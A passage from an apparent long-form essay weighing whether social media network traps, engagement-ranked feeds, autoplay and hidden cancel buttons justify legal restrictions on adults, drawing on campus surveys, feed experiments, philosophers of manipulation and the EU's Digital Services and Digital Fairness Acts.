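The right-hand column shows how hard the trap is to escape. If all the members agreed to quit the app, each could gain $10 by secretly going back, perhaps because the app has other things to watch and the only member using it would hear the gossip first. The agreement would probably collapse. If going back alone were instead worth −$10, nobody would want to, and the club would only need to choose a date to leave.

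A product has network effects when it becomes more useful as more people use it. It becomes a trap when its growth harms people who don't use it, and some of them join only to escape that harm. Network effects alone do not create a trap. For example, a payment app may become more useful as it spreads without making life worse for people who use cash.

### What students would pay

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) looked for such a trap among American college students in the summer of 2023. Their main samples included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. They first asked each student the least money she would accept to leave the platform for four weeks while everyone else stayed. A computer would then draw an offer, and she could receive it only if it was at least as high as the amount she had named, so she had no reason to exaggerate.

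Next, the students named a price for leaving if the researchers had also asked every other participant at their university to leave. Finally, they learned that one randomly chosen student might decide whether all the participants, including herself, would leave together. The researchers would pay the others the amounts they had asked for. Students who wanted a joint break then chose between it and a sum of money. The first sum was random, and the researchers raised or lowered it after each answer until they knew roughly how much the student would give up for the break.

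| Active users' answers | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average price for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average price for leaving when others had been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average payment they would make for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |
| Would prefer to live in a world without the platform | 33% | 57% |

The average user therefore wanted payment to leave on their own but would have paid for everyone to leave. Among users who wanted a world without the platform, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok mentioned a fear of missing out when asked why they still used it, and a third of those on TikTok mentioned addiction. The second row of the table suggests that an agreement to leave would be hard to keep, since students still wanted payment to stay off when the others had been asked to leave. In a similar experiment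 with map apps, users on average wanted the apps to remain, so the questions do not simply lead people to wish products away.

Students who did not use the platforms matter more for the harm principle, because they did not choose the product. On average, they would have paid $65 for other students to leave TikTok and $39 for them to leave Instagram, though the Instagram figure comes from only 25 people.

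The obvious objection is that these answers concern a situation nobody has experienced. The researchers had said they would carry out a joint break if they recruited two thirds of the students at a university. They never came close, so there was no break, and they acknowledge that their wording may have bordered on deception. On average, Instagram users had put the chance of a break at about 45%. Those who thought a break more likely did not value the platform's presence more highly, which gives some reassurance that the others were not just answering carelessly. But each student had only a tiny chance of deciding the outcome.

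The answers also don't fit together well. Although 60% of TikTok users would have paid for a joint break, only 33% preferred a world without TikTok. For Instagram, more users preferred a world without the app than would have paid for a joint break. A month's break on one campus is different from a world without the app, but it is hard to see why that would lower the share for TikTok and raise it for Instagram.

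The sample raises further doubts. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users were willing to take part in the deactivation study. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39% wanted a world without the platform, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The survey also took place during the summer break, when students probably saw less of their friends than in term.

Students may also have misjudged what would replace the platform. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that the value people placed on other social apps rose more when TikTok was banned for everyone than when only one person left it. If a whole campus gave up TikTok, much of its social life might move to another app, and students might fear missing out there too.

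The campus study is good evidence that the price people ask to leave a platform by themselves exaggerates what it is worth to them, but much weaker evidence that they would be happier without it. A better test would be to pay all the students at several colleges to leave the platform for a month and then let them vote on whether to stay off it.

### Fashions, languages and working hours

Libertarians can reply that people have always influenced one another in this way. When most families in a valley start speaking the national language, those who speak only the local one find it harder to get work and make friends. A man who hates ties may wear one because everyone else at the office does, but few people would want ties banned. The man and the local-language speakers might prefer others to have chosen differently, but nobody has wronged them.

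The campus researchers' survey of other products supports the libertarian case here. Of the people who owned a luxury brand's products, 44% said they would prefer a world without the brand. Among iPhone owners, 91% wanted Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. If wishing that a product did not exist were enough to justify restricting it, restrictions on luxury goods would be justified too.

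Mill also denied that every harm to others justifies interference. A candidate who wins a job disappoints the other applicants, but Mill thought society should protect them only from force, fraud and treachery. Nozick's argument about the last couple to marry leads to a similar conclusion, since the woman's friends were entitled to join the app.

However, Mill recognised a case much like the running club. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he imagined factory workers who would all be better off working nine hours a day instead of ten. Any one of them could gain by working the extra hour while the others stopped, so the shorter day might not last without a law. He argued that such a law would help the workers act on their own judgement of their interests rather than overrule it. A law that ended a collective trap could be defended in the same way, and would not be paternalistic towards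 the people who wanted it.

But Mill supposed that the workers generally agreed, and the students did not. More than half of the Instagram users would not have paid for a joint break, and a law that imposed one would have taken away something they wanted. Even the researchers doubt that their findings justify broad restrictions on adults. *Product market traps in social media*, a policy paper by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), points out that older adults may fear missing out less than students do and may use platforms more for information and entertainment. Groups can also try to take breaks together without a law. Some of the researchers founded Nomo, a company that encourages people to spend time away from social media together, though they admit that nobody knows whether such schemes will spread.

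The comparison with fashions and languages is also incomplete, because no language has an owner who profits when life gets harder for people who don't speak it. A platform can attract users by improving its service or by making it more unpleasant to stay away. According to the policy paper, people without an account can't see the comments on TikTok videos or full threads on X. These restrictions may have innocent purposes, such as keeping out bots that copy posts. But if a company adopted one mainly to make outsiders feel excluded, critics could object to it without claiming that the woman's friends had harmed her by joining.

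### Feeds and political opinion

A feed could also harm people who never use it by changing how its users think and vote. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, by Gauthier and colleagues, showed that a feed in real use can change political opinions. The experiment randomly assigned people on X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed. The results depend on which feed people were using at the start, which was the chronological one for about a quarter of them and the algorithmic one for the rest.

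Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched from it to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching the algorithm off changed each figure by about one point or less, which could easily be chance. Neither switch measurably changed which party people supported, how much they disliked the other party or how satisfied they were with their lives.

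The algorithm showed people more conservative posts and more posts by political activists, while posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often. It may have favoured the right before Elon Musk bought Twitter. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), a study by the company, kept nearly two million daily users on a chronological feed for comparison. It found the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries it examined.

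Researchers working with Meta had found no such political effects during the 2020 US election. When they replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones, people used the platforms less and saw different political content, but their political attitudes and level of polarisation did not detectably change.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Meta experiment tested only switching the algorithm off, and switching it off had no political effect on X either. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to people continuing to follow accounts, particularly those of conservative activists, after the algorithm is off. An experiment that begins after years of algorithmic ranking may therefore miss the ranking's effect.

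Other differences may matter too. The platforms have different owners and audiences. The X study also asked about current events, and people may change their minds about those more easily than about which party they support. Its result rests on about 1,200 people who had actively chosen a chronological feed. They were older and more educated than the other participants. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but these people may also have wanted more control over what they saw. To find out whether Facebook's feed has similar effects, researchers would need people who had never used its algorithm, and there can't be many left.

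Feeds can also change how people feel about their political opponents, even though X's feed as a whole did not. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports two experiments in which researchers moved hostile partisan posts up or down in people's X feeds. This changed how much participants disliked the other party but had no measurable effect on how long they spent on X or how often they opened it. If that holds for whole platforms, a company could show people less hostility without losing much engagement.

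A libertarian can accept all these findings and still deny that they show any harm. Newspapers, preachers and relatives constantly change people's opinions without harming them, and a man who comes to think worse of Zelensky has not been injured. Neither has his neighbour, since voters have to accept each other's votes. Critics who call the change a harm because it was conservative would also have to welcome the same influence if it had moved opinion the other way.

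This reply is convincing about the change of opinion itself. Critics can still object that one company should not be able to move the opinions of millions of people by adjusting a formula those people cannot inspect. This objection is to concentrated power, and it also applies to newspaper owners, though a newspaper's readers can all see the same front page. To rely on the harm principle instead, critics would have to identify an injury to someone, such as violence against election officials, and show that the ranking made it more likely. The experiments on X and Meta's platforms measured what people thought and did online, but not whether anyone was hurt as a result.

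## Ask whether manipulation would justify a legal restriction

The law forbids fraud, but in general it does not forbid manipulation. A critic who has shown that the video app manipulates the woman therefore still needs a reason for the law to intervene. The usual argument starts from a principle that libertarians accept:

1. The law should not restrict an adult's voluntary choices for her own good.
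2. A choice that someone obtains by manipulation is not fully voluntary.
3. The feed manipulates people into staying longer.
4. So the extra time they spend is not fully voluntary.
5. So a law that restricts the platform protects their choices instead of overriding them, and is not hard paternalism.

Critics like this argument because they can make it without claiming that watching videos is a bad way to spend an evening. If it works, they can support a restriction and still respect every voluntary choice.

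### Where a libertarian can resist

A libertarian can't reject the first step, because it is her own principle. Some philosophers, such as Arneson, do reject it. They would override some voluntary choices for people's own good, so they don't need the rest of the argument.

Rejecting the second step would commit the libertarian to an implausible view of consent. She could say that the woman chose freely because she could have closed the app at any time. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethicists widely believe that manipulation undermines a patient's consent. If a surgeon plays on a man's vanity until he agrees to an operation he doesn't need, the libertarian would have to say that his consent was as valid as anyone else's.

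The libertarian can easily reject the third step for autoplay and ranking, since philosophers disagree about whether these are manipulation. A company that hides its cancel button is harder to defend. This reply also depends on facts about each company, and those facts could count against her.

She can also accept the first three steps and point out that "not fully voluntary" is a weak conclusion. By Feinberg's standard, a choice that takes up fifty minutes of her time need not be very voluntary. But this reply commits her to a sliding scale, so she would have to allow more interference with an app that manipulated people into gambling away their savings.

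The libertarian can most easily resist the last step, from manipulation to legal restriction. Suppose 100 people leave autoplay on. It keeps 30 of them watching against their own judgement and saves the other 70 a tap. Banning autoplay protects the choices of the 30 but overrides those of the 70, and for them it is still hard paternalism. If the libertarian makes this reply, she gives up her objection to rules that help the 30 without binding the 70, such as a required off switch. She also can't object on these grounds to a rule against hiding the cancel button, because no customer chooses to have it hidden.

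Even if every step succeeds, the argument answers only the charge of paternalism. A law can respect people's choices and still be useless or expensive. Critics also need to explain why manipulation is bad enough to justify using the law against it.

### Why manipulation is wrong

The simplest explanation of why manipulation is wrong is that it harms people. A salesman who plays on a widow's loneliness to sell her worthless insurance leaves her poorer. But few philosophers think harm is the whole explanation, because manipulation can seem wrong even when it benefits its target. People who object to being nudged towards healthier food, for example, don't usually drop the objection when they learn that the food did them good. If harm were all that mattered, the law's response should depend on how much people lose. Allcott and colleagues put the average loss from self-control problems at about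 22 cents a day, which would hardly justify restricting everyone, though some people lose far more.

Many philosophers think manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy. This is plausible, but manipulation can also leave someone more autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that improves her critical thinking and opens up new careers. Defenders of the autonomy account can reply that the teacher temporarily reduced the student's autonomy in order to increase it later, which would explain why honest persuasion would still have been better. On this account, a law should help people decide for themselves. A rule that made the app stop and ask the woman whether she wanted another video might do that, whereas a compulsory one-hour limit would replace the company's influence with an official's decision.

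Others say that manipulators treat people as things to be operated. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons only as "causal levers", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it works. Massimo Renzo adds that manipulation makes a person's ability to act for reasons serve the manipulator's ends, rather than switching that ability off. He thinks this is true even when the manipulator wants to help, because the manipulator still imposes his own aim on someone who should be free to decide whether and how to pursue her goals.

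Mills's description fits an engagement-ranked feed well, because the ranking formula doesn't account for whether the woman has a good reason to stay. But disrespect is a poor basis for a law. An abstract of Sunstein's *Manipulation As Theft* points out that lies, unkindness and even cruelty are not illegal as such.

On any of these accounts, manipulation can be harmless in some settings. Film directors play on their audiences' emotions and footballers trick their opponents without wronging anyone. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved. Someone who opens a video app for entertainment has arguably invited some emotional manipulation, as a cinema audience has, but she has not invited it on the page where she manages her subscription.

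### Does manipulation leave choice intact?

The philosopher Sarah Buss (2005) denies that the duty not to manipulate people has much to do with autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that manipulation does not take away its target's ability to choose, and usually depends on the target making a choice. She also argues that an autonomous person would not always reject manipulation, because much of it is benign or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which people often encourage in each other by means that we could fairly call manipulative.

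If Buss is right, platforms never took away people's choices, so a restriction cannot restore them. The numbered argument would then fail at its second step. But Buss accepts that manipulation can be wrong, mostly for reasons other than autonomy. A legislator who agreed with her could still forbid a manipulative practice because, for instance, it cost people money.

Libertarians should be wary of borrowing her argument, since she also applies it to deception. A man who buys a used car after the seller has wound back the odometer also makes his own choice. If that were enough to make the sale legitimate, the case against fraud would fail too. A libertarian would need another ground for banning fraud, such as that the seller took payment for a low-mileage car and did not deliver one.

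There are reasonable replies to both parts of Buss's argument. A false belief may leave a person's values and reasoning intact but still prevent her from doing what she has decided to do, which is plausibly a loss of autonomy. And the kinds of manipulation that an autonomous person would accept may not be the wrongful ones. Someone might be touched to learn how carefully her husband had planned their first few dates, but she would probably feel differently about a company that tried six places for its cancel link and kept the one that fewest people found.

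Sophie Gibert (2023) argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it violates some other right, never simply because it is manipulation. In an abstract reproduced by Soziopolis, she explains that these are rights against other people's interference, not rights against being prevented from acting autonomously.

Gibert's evidence includes legal advocacy, negotiation and games, where she thinks manipulative tactics can be innocent. *Manipulation in Work and Play* replies that people disagree about the ethics of such tactics in these areas, so Gibert's intuitions prove little. It also argues that the more serious question is whether manipulation is wrong by default. Gibert's view has trouble with cases like Adams, who openly tempted an alcoholic colleague to drink so that he would get the promotion. He clearly wronged her, but it is hard to name a right he violated without inventing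 one for the purpose.

If Gibert is right, legislators can stop trying to define manipulation and ask which right a practice violates. A company that obstructs cancellation arguably violates the woman's right to her money. If it inferred that she was lonely from data she gave for another purpose, it may have violated her privacy. Autoplay does not seem to violate any familiar right. A follower of Nozick could accept all of this.

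But the dispute then becomes about which rights people have. *The Commodification of Attention* (Campbell, 2025) defends a right to control one's own attention and reviews earlier arguments for it. Jasper Tran treats attention as a person's property. Bartlomiej Chomanski derives the right from a right against interference with one's mind, which he justifies in the same way as the right against interference with one's body. Campbell suggests that both arguments can rest on the idea that we own our minds and bodies. Nozick starts from the same idea, so a libertarian who says that the woman's attention belongs to her must explain why a company may use any means short of force and lies to capture it.

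Her best answer is that the woman gave it her attention. Campbell replies that consent requires the ability to pay attention, so a company that captures people's attention undermines their ability to consent. This seems exaggerated for someone who opened the app deliberately and could put it down. Campbell also limits the right, since otherwise tapping a stranger on the shoulder would be wrong. He objects only to "supernormal stimuli", exaggerated versions of things that humans evolved to respond to, which are much harder to ignore than the originals. But this difficulty is a matter of degree, and a court would struggle to say when a bright red notification stops being an ordinary distraction.

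### How close is manipulation to fraud?

In English and American law, someone who sues for fraud must generally prove that the defendant made a false statement of fact, knowing it was false or not caring whether it was true. The defendant must also have meant the person suing to rely on the statement, and that person must have relied on it and lost something as a result. Consumer law often forbids misleading practices even without proof that the company meant to deceive.

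| Practice | Is there a false statement? | Is it fraud? |
|---|---|---|
| An invented message that a discount ends in ten minutes | Yes | Yes, if she pays because of it |
| A free trial that turns into a paid subscription, as the small print explains | No, but the true statement is hard to find | Usually not |
| A cancel button that is hard to find | Not unless the page suggests that she can't cancel | Usually not |
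| A streak | No | No |
| Autoplay | No | No |
| Stories about desertion, shown to lonely people because they keep watching | Not if the stories are true and the company has promised nothing else | No |

Most manipulative practices therefore fall outside fraud. But libertarians forbid fraud because the victim never agreed to what she got, and that reason also applies to some practices that the law doesn't count as fraud. A customer who could not reasonably have noticed that her free trial would become a subscription did not agree to pay for one, and a customer who has tried and failed to cancel no longer agrees to pay. To be consistent, libertarians should accept some rules about hidden charges and obstructed cancellation, even where nobody has lied.

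Autoplay differs from fraud because it affects how people act on accurate information rather than giving them false information about a deal. The woman expected another video and got one, so any mistake she made was about whether to watch it. Libertarians can reasonably say that the law should ensure that people know what they are agreeing to, then let them decide whether it is worthwhile.

Critics can answer that other things besides false information can spoil consent. Courts in England and the United States set aside some gifts and contracts because of undue influence. A carer might, for example, use an elderly man's dependence on her to make him sign over his house without lying to him. But these cases usually involve a relationship of trust or dependence, and the court undoes a particular transaction after examining what happened between two people. A video app has millions of users,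 most of whom do not depend on it in this way. The doctrine shows that the law can recognise manipulation without fraud, but it gives little support to a general restriction.

### Sunstein's right against manipulation

The strictest libertarians would have the law forbid only force and fraud. In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, Sunstein (2025) says he thinks people also have a moral right against manipulation, and that the law should begin to protect it by prohibiting the most egregious practices. He compares these to theft, which the law should forbid whether the thief uses force, lies or manipulation. His examples are hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time. In *Manipulation as Theft*, he stresses that such practices may not count as fraud or deception, so he thinks laws against fraud are not enough.

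Sunstein is wary of a general legal right against manipulation, because such a law could be too vague and forbid too much. His own earlier paper, *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), called an action manipulative if it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflective choice. If that were the law, a company's lawyer could not tell whether a streak was legal, because she would not know how much reflection is sufficient. The definition might also cover perfume advertisements and photographs of hungry children in charity appeals. A short list of forbidden practices would avoid most of this uncertainty, but companies could invent practices that are not on it.

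The practices Sunstein would restrict first are close to those a consistent libertarian should already accept restricting. Sunstein and a strict libertarian would disagree about a company that tells every customer in large type, before she signs up, that she can cancel only by registered letter. The libertarian would say that she knew the terms and accepted them, while Sunstein could still object that the company was making it needlessly hard to leave. Neither position gives a clear reason to ban autoplay or engagement ranking, which are not among Sunstein's examples of theft.

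His reasons for opposing manipulation also count against some restrictions. According to a summary of his *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), manipulation, lies and paternalistic coercion are wrong for similar reasons. All three fail to respect people's autonomy, and they replace people's choices about their own lives with those of outsiders, who probably know less about what would be good for them. If that is right, an official should not forbid the woman to watch for an hour, for the same reasons that a company should not trick her into it.

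Debates about sex raise a further difficulty for drawing the line at force and fraud. Some liberals hold that sexual activity is morally unproblematic as long as nobody uses force or fraud or takes advantage of someone's desperate circumstances. *Sexual liberalism and seduction* argues that anyone who holds this view out of respect for autonomy should also object to some kinds of seduction that use none of these. A libertarian who values autonomy faces the same argument about platforms. She can avoid it by relying on property rights instead, as Nozick did, but then she can no longer say that she opposes restrictions out of respect for autonomy. The argument about seduction concerns morality, so it does not show that the law should intervene.

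### The case for going further

Some critics want the law to do more than forbid a few tricks. The business ethicists Vikram Bhargava and Manuel Velasquez argue that companies act wrongly when they addict people to social media. They think this harms users in a demeaning way, because users supply the data used to addict them. They also call it exploitative, because the internet has a large and legitimate place in people's lives. Someone who needs her phone for work carries the app with her all day, so she can't avoid it as easily as a gambler can avoid casinos.

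Their argument is strongest for users who meet the demanding definition of addiction they adopt. Among other things, the activity must dominate a person's thoughts, stopping must distress her, and she must relapse after trying to quit. Anderson and Wood found that only 2% of the Instagram users they studied had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. A wrong to 2% of users can still be serious, and a company that knew who they were would have a duty to stop making things worse for them, but this would not show that the other 98% need protection. The point about the internet's place in people's lives is also weaker for a video app than for email or maps, since few adults need short videos to do their jobs.

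Clinton Castro and Adam Pham assess the attention economy as a whole, the market in which companies attract people's attention and sell it to advertisers. They use a test from the philosopher Debra Satz, under which a market is noxious if it produces harmful outcomes and reflects weakened agency. According to Campbell's summary, they argue that the attention economy meets both conditions because it harms individuals through loneliness and mental illness, harms society through polarisation, and encourages addictions and habits that undermine rational agency.

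The experiments on adults only partly support this case, since the average harms to users were modest and the political results were mixed. If some harm and some weakness were enough to condemn a market, we would also have to condemn the markets for wine and chocolate, so the case depends on how much of each is required. Castro and Pham themselves suggest only mild remedies: informing users of the effects, as cigarette packets do, and limiting children's access.

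Campbell thinks this doesn't go far enough. He thinks the underlying mistake is treating attention as a commodity at all. Competition between restaurants improves the food, but competition for attention drives companies into every part of people's lives, because attention is scarce and people grow used to each new way of attracting it. He therefore defends coercive paternalism, meaning laws that would end the business of selling attention to advertisers. The apps could continue, perhaps by charging a monthly fee. He points out that governments already ban markets in organs and votes.

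If companies do violate a right to attention, Campbell doesn't need to call his proposal paternalism, because a law that stops them would protect people from a wrong, as a law against assault does. The proposal is paternalistic towards users who know that an app sells their attention and would still rather watch advertisements than pay. He gives their preference little weight, saying that at best "some users will have fun". But the presumption of liberty protects fun too, and the median Facebook user in the 2018 experiment wanted $100 to give up the site for a month.

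A law that made every app charge a fee might also fail, leaving companies competing for people's time much as before. To show how far competition for attention can go, Campbell quotes the head of Netflix, who said that his company was competing with sleep. Netflix earned its money from subscriptions at the time.

The Argument's *Treat Big Tech like Big Tobacco* prefers lawsuits to a ban. It argues that courts should make the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply pay for it, which for a harmful feed would usually be the company. Courts would not have to define manipulation, and damages would reflect actual injuries. But lawsuits would do little for the woman, who would struggle to prove that one lost hour was an injury.

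### When the state does the steering

Regulators also influence people, sometimes with methods that resemble those of platforms. *Nudging and Social Media* (Campbell, 2022) describes how Austria presumed that people consented to donate their organs unless they opted out, while Germany asked them to opt in. Consent rates were 99% in Austria and 12% in Germany. Netflix used the same technique in 2012 when it made the next episode play unless the viewer stopped it. Critics who call autoplay manipulative because it exploits inertia therefore need to explain why Austria's policy was not manipulative too.

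In that paper Campbell argued that neither is manipulation. He thought most platform nudges were permissible in principle because they are visible and easy to resist. He also applied what defenders of nudging call the publicity principle, which permits only nudges the designer would be willing to defend openly to the people affected. Few people would be shocked to learn that Facebook sends notifications to bring them back. He thought the wrong lay in what the nudges encourage, such as spending an unhealthy amount of time on an app.

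If platforms only steer people towards something bad, without manipulating them, the third step of the numbered argument is false. Anyone who still wanted a restriction would have to return to the hard paternalist argument that using the platforms is itself bad for people.

Critics who think that nudges can manipulate have to apply the same standard to governments. Sunstein does so in an abstract of *Manipulation As Theft*, where he writes that the moral prohibition on manipulation should bind officials and regulators as well as private institutions. Officials could still influence people in some ways. Campbell describes a campaign in Montana that told students their peers drank less than many had assumed, and the students drank less as a result. The campaign changed their behaviour by correcting a mistake, so it would not count as manipulation on most accounts.

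Default settings are a harder case. A law that made companies switch autoplay off by default would leave people free to turn it on, but it would rely on the same inertia as the company's default. Supporters could say that the government has a better motive, since it earns nothing from the result. However, a libertarian who accepts public choice theory will doubt this, and good motives would not satisfy Renzo anyway. The law could instead require what Campbell calls a mandated choice, in which the app asks each new user whether she wants autoplay and does not continue until she answers. This would not rely on her inertia, though the wording of the question could still influence her.

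### Who decides that a choice was manipulated?

The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argued in *Phishing for Phools* (2015) that free markets reward businesses for exploiting people's weaknesses. Their examples include Cinnabon, which attracts customers with the smell of its 880-calorie cinnamon rolls, and the funeral director who arranges his coffins so that grieving families choose an expensive one. In *Cinnabon, Caskets, Catfood, and the Tyranny of Experts*, a post on the libertarian blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Sarah Skwire replied that the book showed contempt for the choices of people poorer than its authors. She noted that it did not mention the bakery at Whole Foods, an upmarket grocery chain.

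She also drew on Maud Pember Reeves's study of the household budgets of poor London families, published in 1913. Some of these families spent up to a tenth of their income on funeral insurance, which wealthier people considered a foolish extravagance. But poor families were likely to lose a child, and they felt that a pauper's funeral lacked dignity and respect for the dead. An observer who knew only what they spent could easily have concluded that insurance salesmen had manipulated them.

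The same mistake is possible with feeds. A professor who watches a prestigious drama until two in the morning may call it gripping, but say that an app manipulated his cleaner into watching make-up videos for just as long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws on Skwire's essay to warn that if we infer manipulation because people chose differently from how we would have chosen, we use the language of autonomy to dismiss their autonomous choices.

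*Phools and Their Money*, Econlib's review of the book, asks for an objective way to distinguish satisfying consumers' wants from manipulating them. Akerlof and Shiller had written of decisions that "no one could possibly want". That test works for a subscription someone is trying to cancel, but not for cinnamon rolls or most videos, which plenty of people want. *Does Cinnabon Prove We're Phools?* (2015), an essay from the libertarian foundation FEE, adds that entrepreneurs can profit by helping people get what they really want, so they have a reason to offer something better. That is a good reply where customers can tell the difference and switch easily, but it is less convincing for an app that people join because all their friends use it.

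Skwire's objection defeats any argument that starts from what people watch or how long they watch it. It has much less force against evidence that comes from the users themselves, because nobody has to assume that an expert knows better. Most participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment would have given up money to keep their time limits, and a customer who searches for the cancel button has made her wishes clear.

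Skwire suggests a similar test. Shiller once bought gourmet cat food, tasted it, and was disgusted that it was far less delicious than the advertisements had promised. He regretted that his cat could not give her opinion. Skwire answered that he could have put down two dishes and watched which one she ate. A platform could let people use the app for a week with autoplay and a week without it, then ask which version they wanted to keep. If most of them kept autoplay, officials would have little reason to say that it had trapped them. If most switched it off and then watched less, critics could object to the old default without judging the quality of the videos.

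## Choose a rule and check it against speech rights

A legislator who thinks that some use of feeds is not fully voluntary still has to choose a rule, and some rules restrict adults much more than others. The table starts with the least restrictive.

| Rule | What an adult loses | Finding that would justify it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of why the app shows each video | Nothing | People choose differently once they know | People read the explanation and carry on |
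| Off switch for a feature | Nothing | Some adults use the feature against their own judgement and want help | Few people find the switch or use it |
| Choice of ranking systems | Nothing | Another ranking would serve some people better than engagement ranking | The alternative is dull, or the app keeps switching back |
| Changed default, such as autoplay off until the user turns it on | A few seconds | Most people reject the feature when asked | People accept the new default as passively as the old one |
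| Ban on a feature | The feature, even if she likes it | The feature works mainly by inducing mistakes, and milder rules don't help | Companies replace it with something similar |
| Liability for harm | Whatever companies remove to avoid lawsuits | A company could cheaply have prevented a serious harm | Small harms never reach court, and cautious companies remove harmless things |
| Ban on a platform | The whole service | The platform seriously harms people who don't use it | Users move to another app |

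Under the presumption of liberty, each step down the table requires stronger evidence. A legislator who skips a step should also have reason to think the milder rule they skipped would fail.

The rules are ranked by what adults lose, not by the form of the law. A ban on hiding the cancel button takes nothing from customers, so it belongs at the top with disclosure. Liability is the hardest rule to place because nobody knows beforehand what companies will remove in response. The 2026 Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube is a poor guide to adults' claims because the plaintiff started using the apps as a child.

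Some of these rules have already had disappointing results in experiments. The warning and labels in Salvi and colleagues' e-book study only slightly changed how many shoppers took a sponsored book, and people were about as satisfied with feeds they set up by hand as with the baseline feed.

### What Europe already requires

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since 2023, uses several of the lighter rules. Platforms must explain in their terms of service what mainly determines their recommendations. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender system that works without profiling, which means using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour.

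A feed without profiling can still be optimised for engagement. The woman's video app could comply by showing her the most-watched videos in her country, which would still rank videos by what holds people's attention, but without profiling her. The experiments that compared engagement ranking with a chronological feed therefore do not show how this option would affect her.

Letting users choose a feed also does little if the app does not save their choice. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to make Facebook and Instagram keep a user's choice of feed, after the campaign group Bits of Freedom complained that the apps switched back to the feed based on profiling.

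The Digital Services Act could also produce much heavier rules. It makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks their services create, including those to users' health. The European Commission relied on that duty in its preliminary findings against TikTok in February 2026. It suggested that TikTok might have to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt its recommender system. TikTok can still contest the findings before any final decision. But if the Commission confirms them, adults could lose infinite scroll on one app even though no legislature has voted to ban the feature.

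### The Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed a more direct law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices and apply to every company that sells to European consumers. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). If they adopt it, companies will have twelve months to comply, and the Commission will be able to fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

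Article 10 would forbid companies to run online interfaces in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or that otherwise materially distorts their economic behaviour. Because the test is what an interface is likely to do, a regulator would not have to prove that anyone at the company meant to manipulate people, but she would still need to know what manipulation is. In the woman's app, a hidden cancel button would clearly count, while people would dispute whether autoplay does.

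The Act partly avoids this problem by listing ten practices that would always be illegal, including fake notifications and deliberately complicated ways of refusing an offer. The Commission could add to the list without new legislation. This would let it ban tricks that companies invent later, but it would also give officials the kind of discretion that public choice theorists distrust.

The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that this confirms an interpretation of the existing directive. This matters because European consumer law protects people's decisions as consumers, and someone watching free videos buys nothing. Under the new wording, the woman makes such a decision each time she stays for another video, so a practice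 that unfairly keeps her there can break the law even if she pays nothing.

This extends the law's reach but does not settle what is unfair. A brilliant documentary might also make her stay when she would otherwise have left. The existing directive addresses this with a test of whether a practice appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision. That test works well for a false claim about a price, but it is harder to apply to autoplay, because the woman knows that another video is coming and may just find it hard to stop.

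Article 17 deals with autoplay more simply. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that services would have to let adults disable any feature that a company designs to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably foresee will encourage it. The second condition resembles Graff's standard of predictable risk, since a company could not escape it by saying it had meant no harm. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the article names autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI.

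### What is an hour worth?

The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the Act could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 for each person in the EU. Kitson reports an older official estimate of €10.3 billion for people's yearly losses from problematic digital practices. The older figure estimates existing losses and the newer one estimates losses the Act would prevent, so subtracting one from the other does not give the value of lost time.

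The estimated cost of lost time depends heavily on how officials price an hour. Allcott and colleagues attributed 48 minutes of daily use to self-control problems but put the cost at about 22 cents, because people get some benefit from those minutes. At a wage of $15 an hour, the same 48 minutes would cost $12, more than fifty times as much. Pricing the woman's unplanned fifty minutes as lost wages would likewise treat the videos she enjoyed as worthless to her.

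An official also has to decide which minutes to count. If he counts all the time people spend beyond their plans, he sides with the planning self against the acting self, which Rizzo and Whitman say economists do too readily. So a legislator should learn how the Commission valued time before using the €13.7 billion figure as evidence for restricting adults. The figure is less controversial as a reason to ban hidden charges, because the victims lose money and agree that they lost it.

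### Does the Act leave the work to users?

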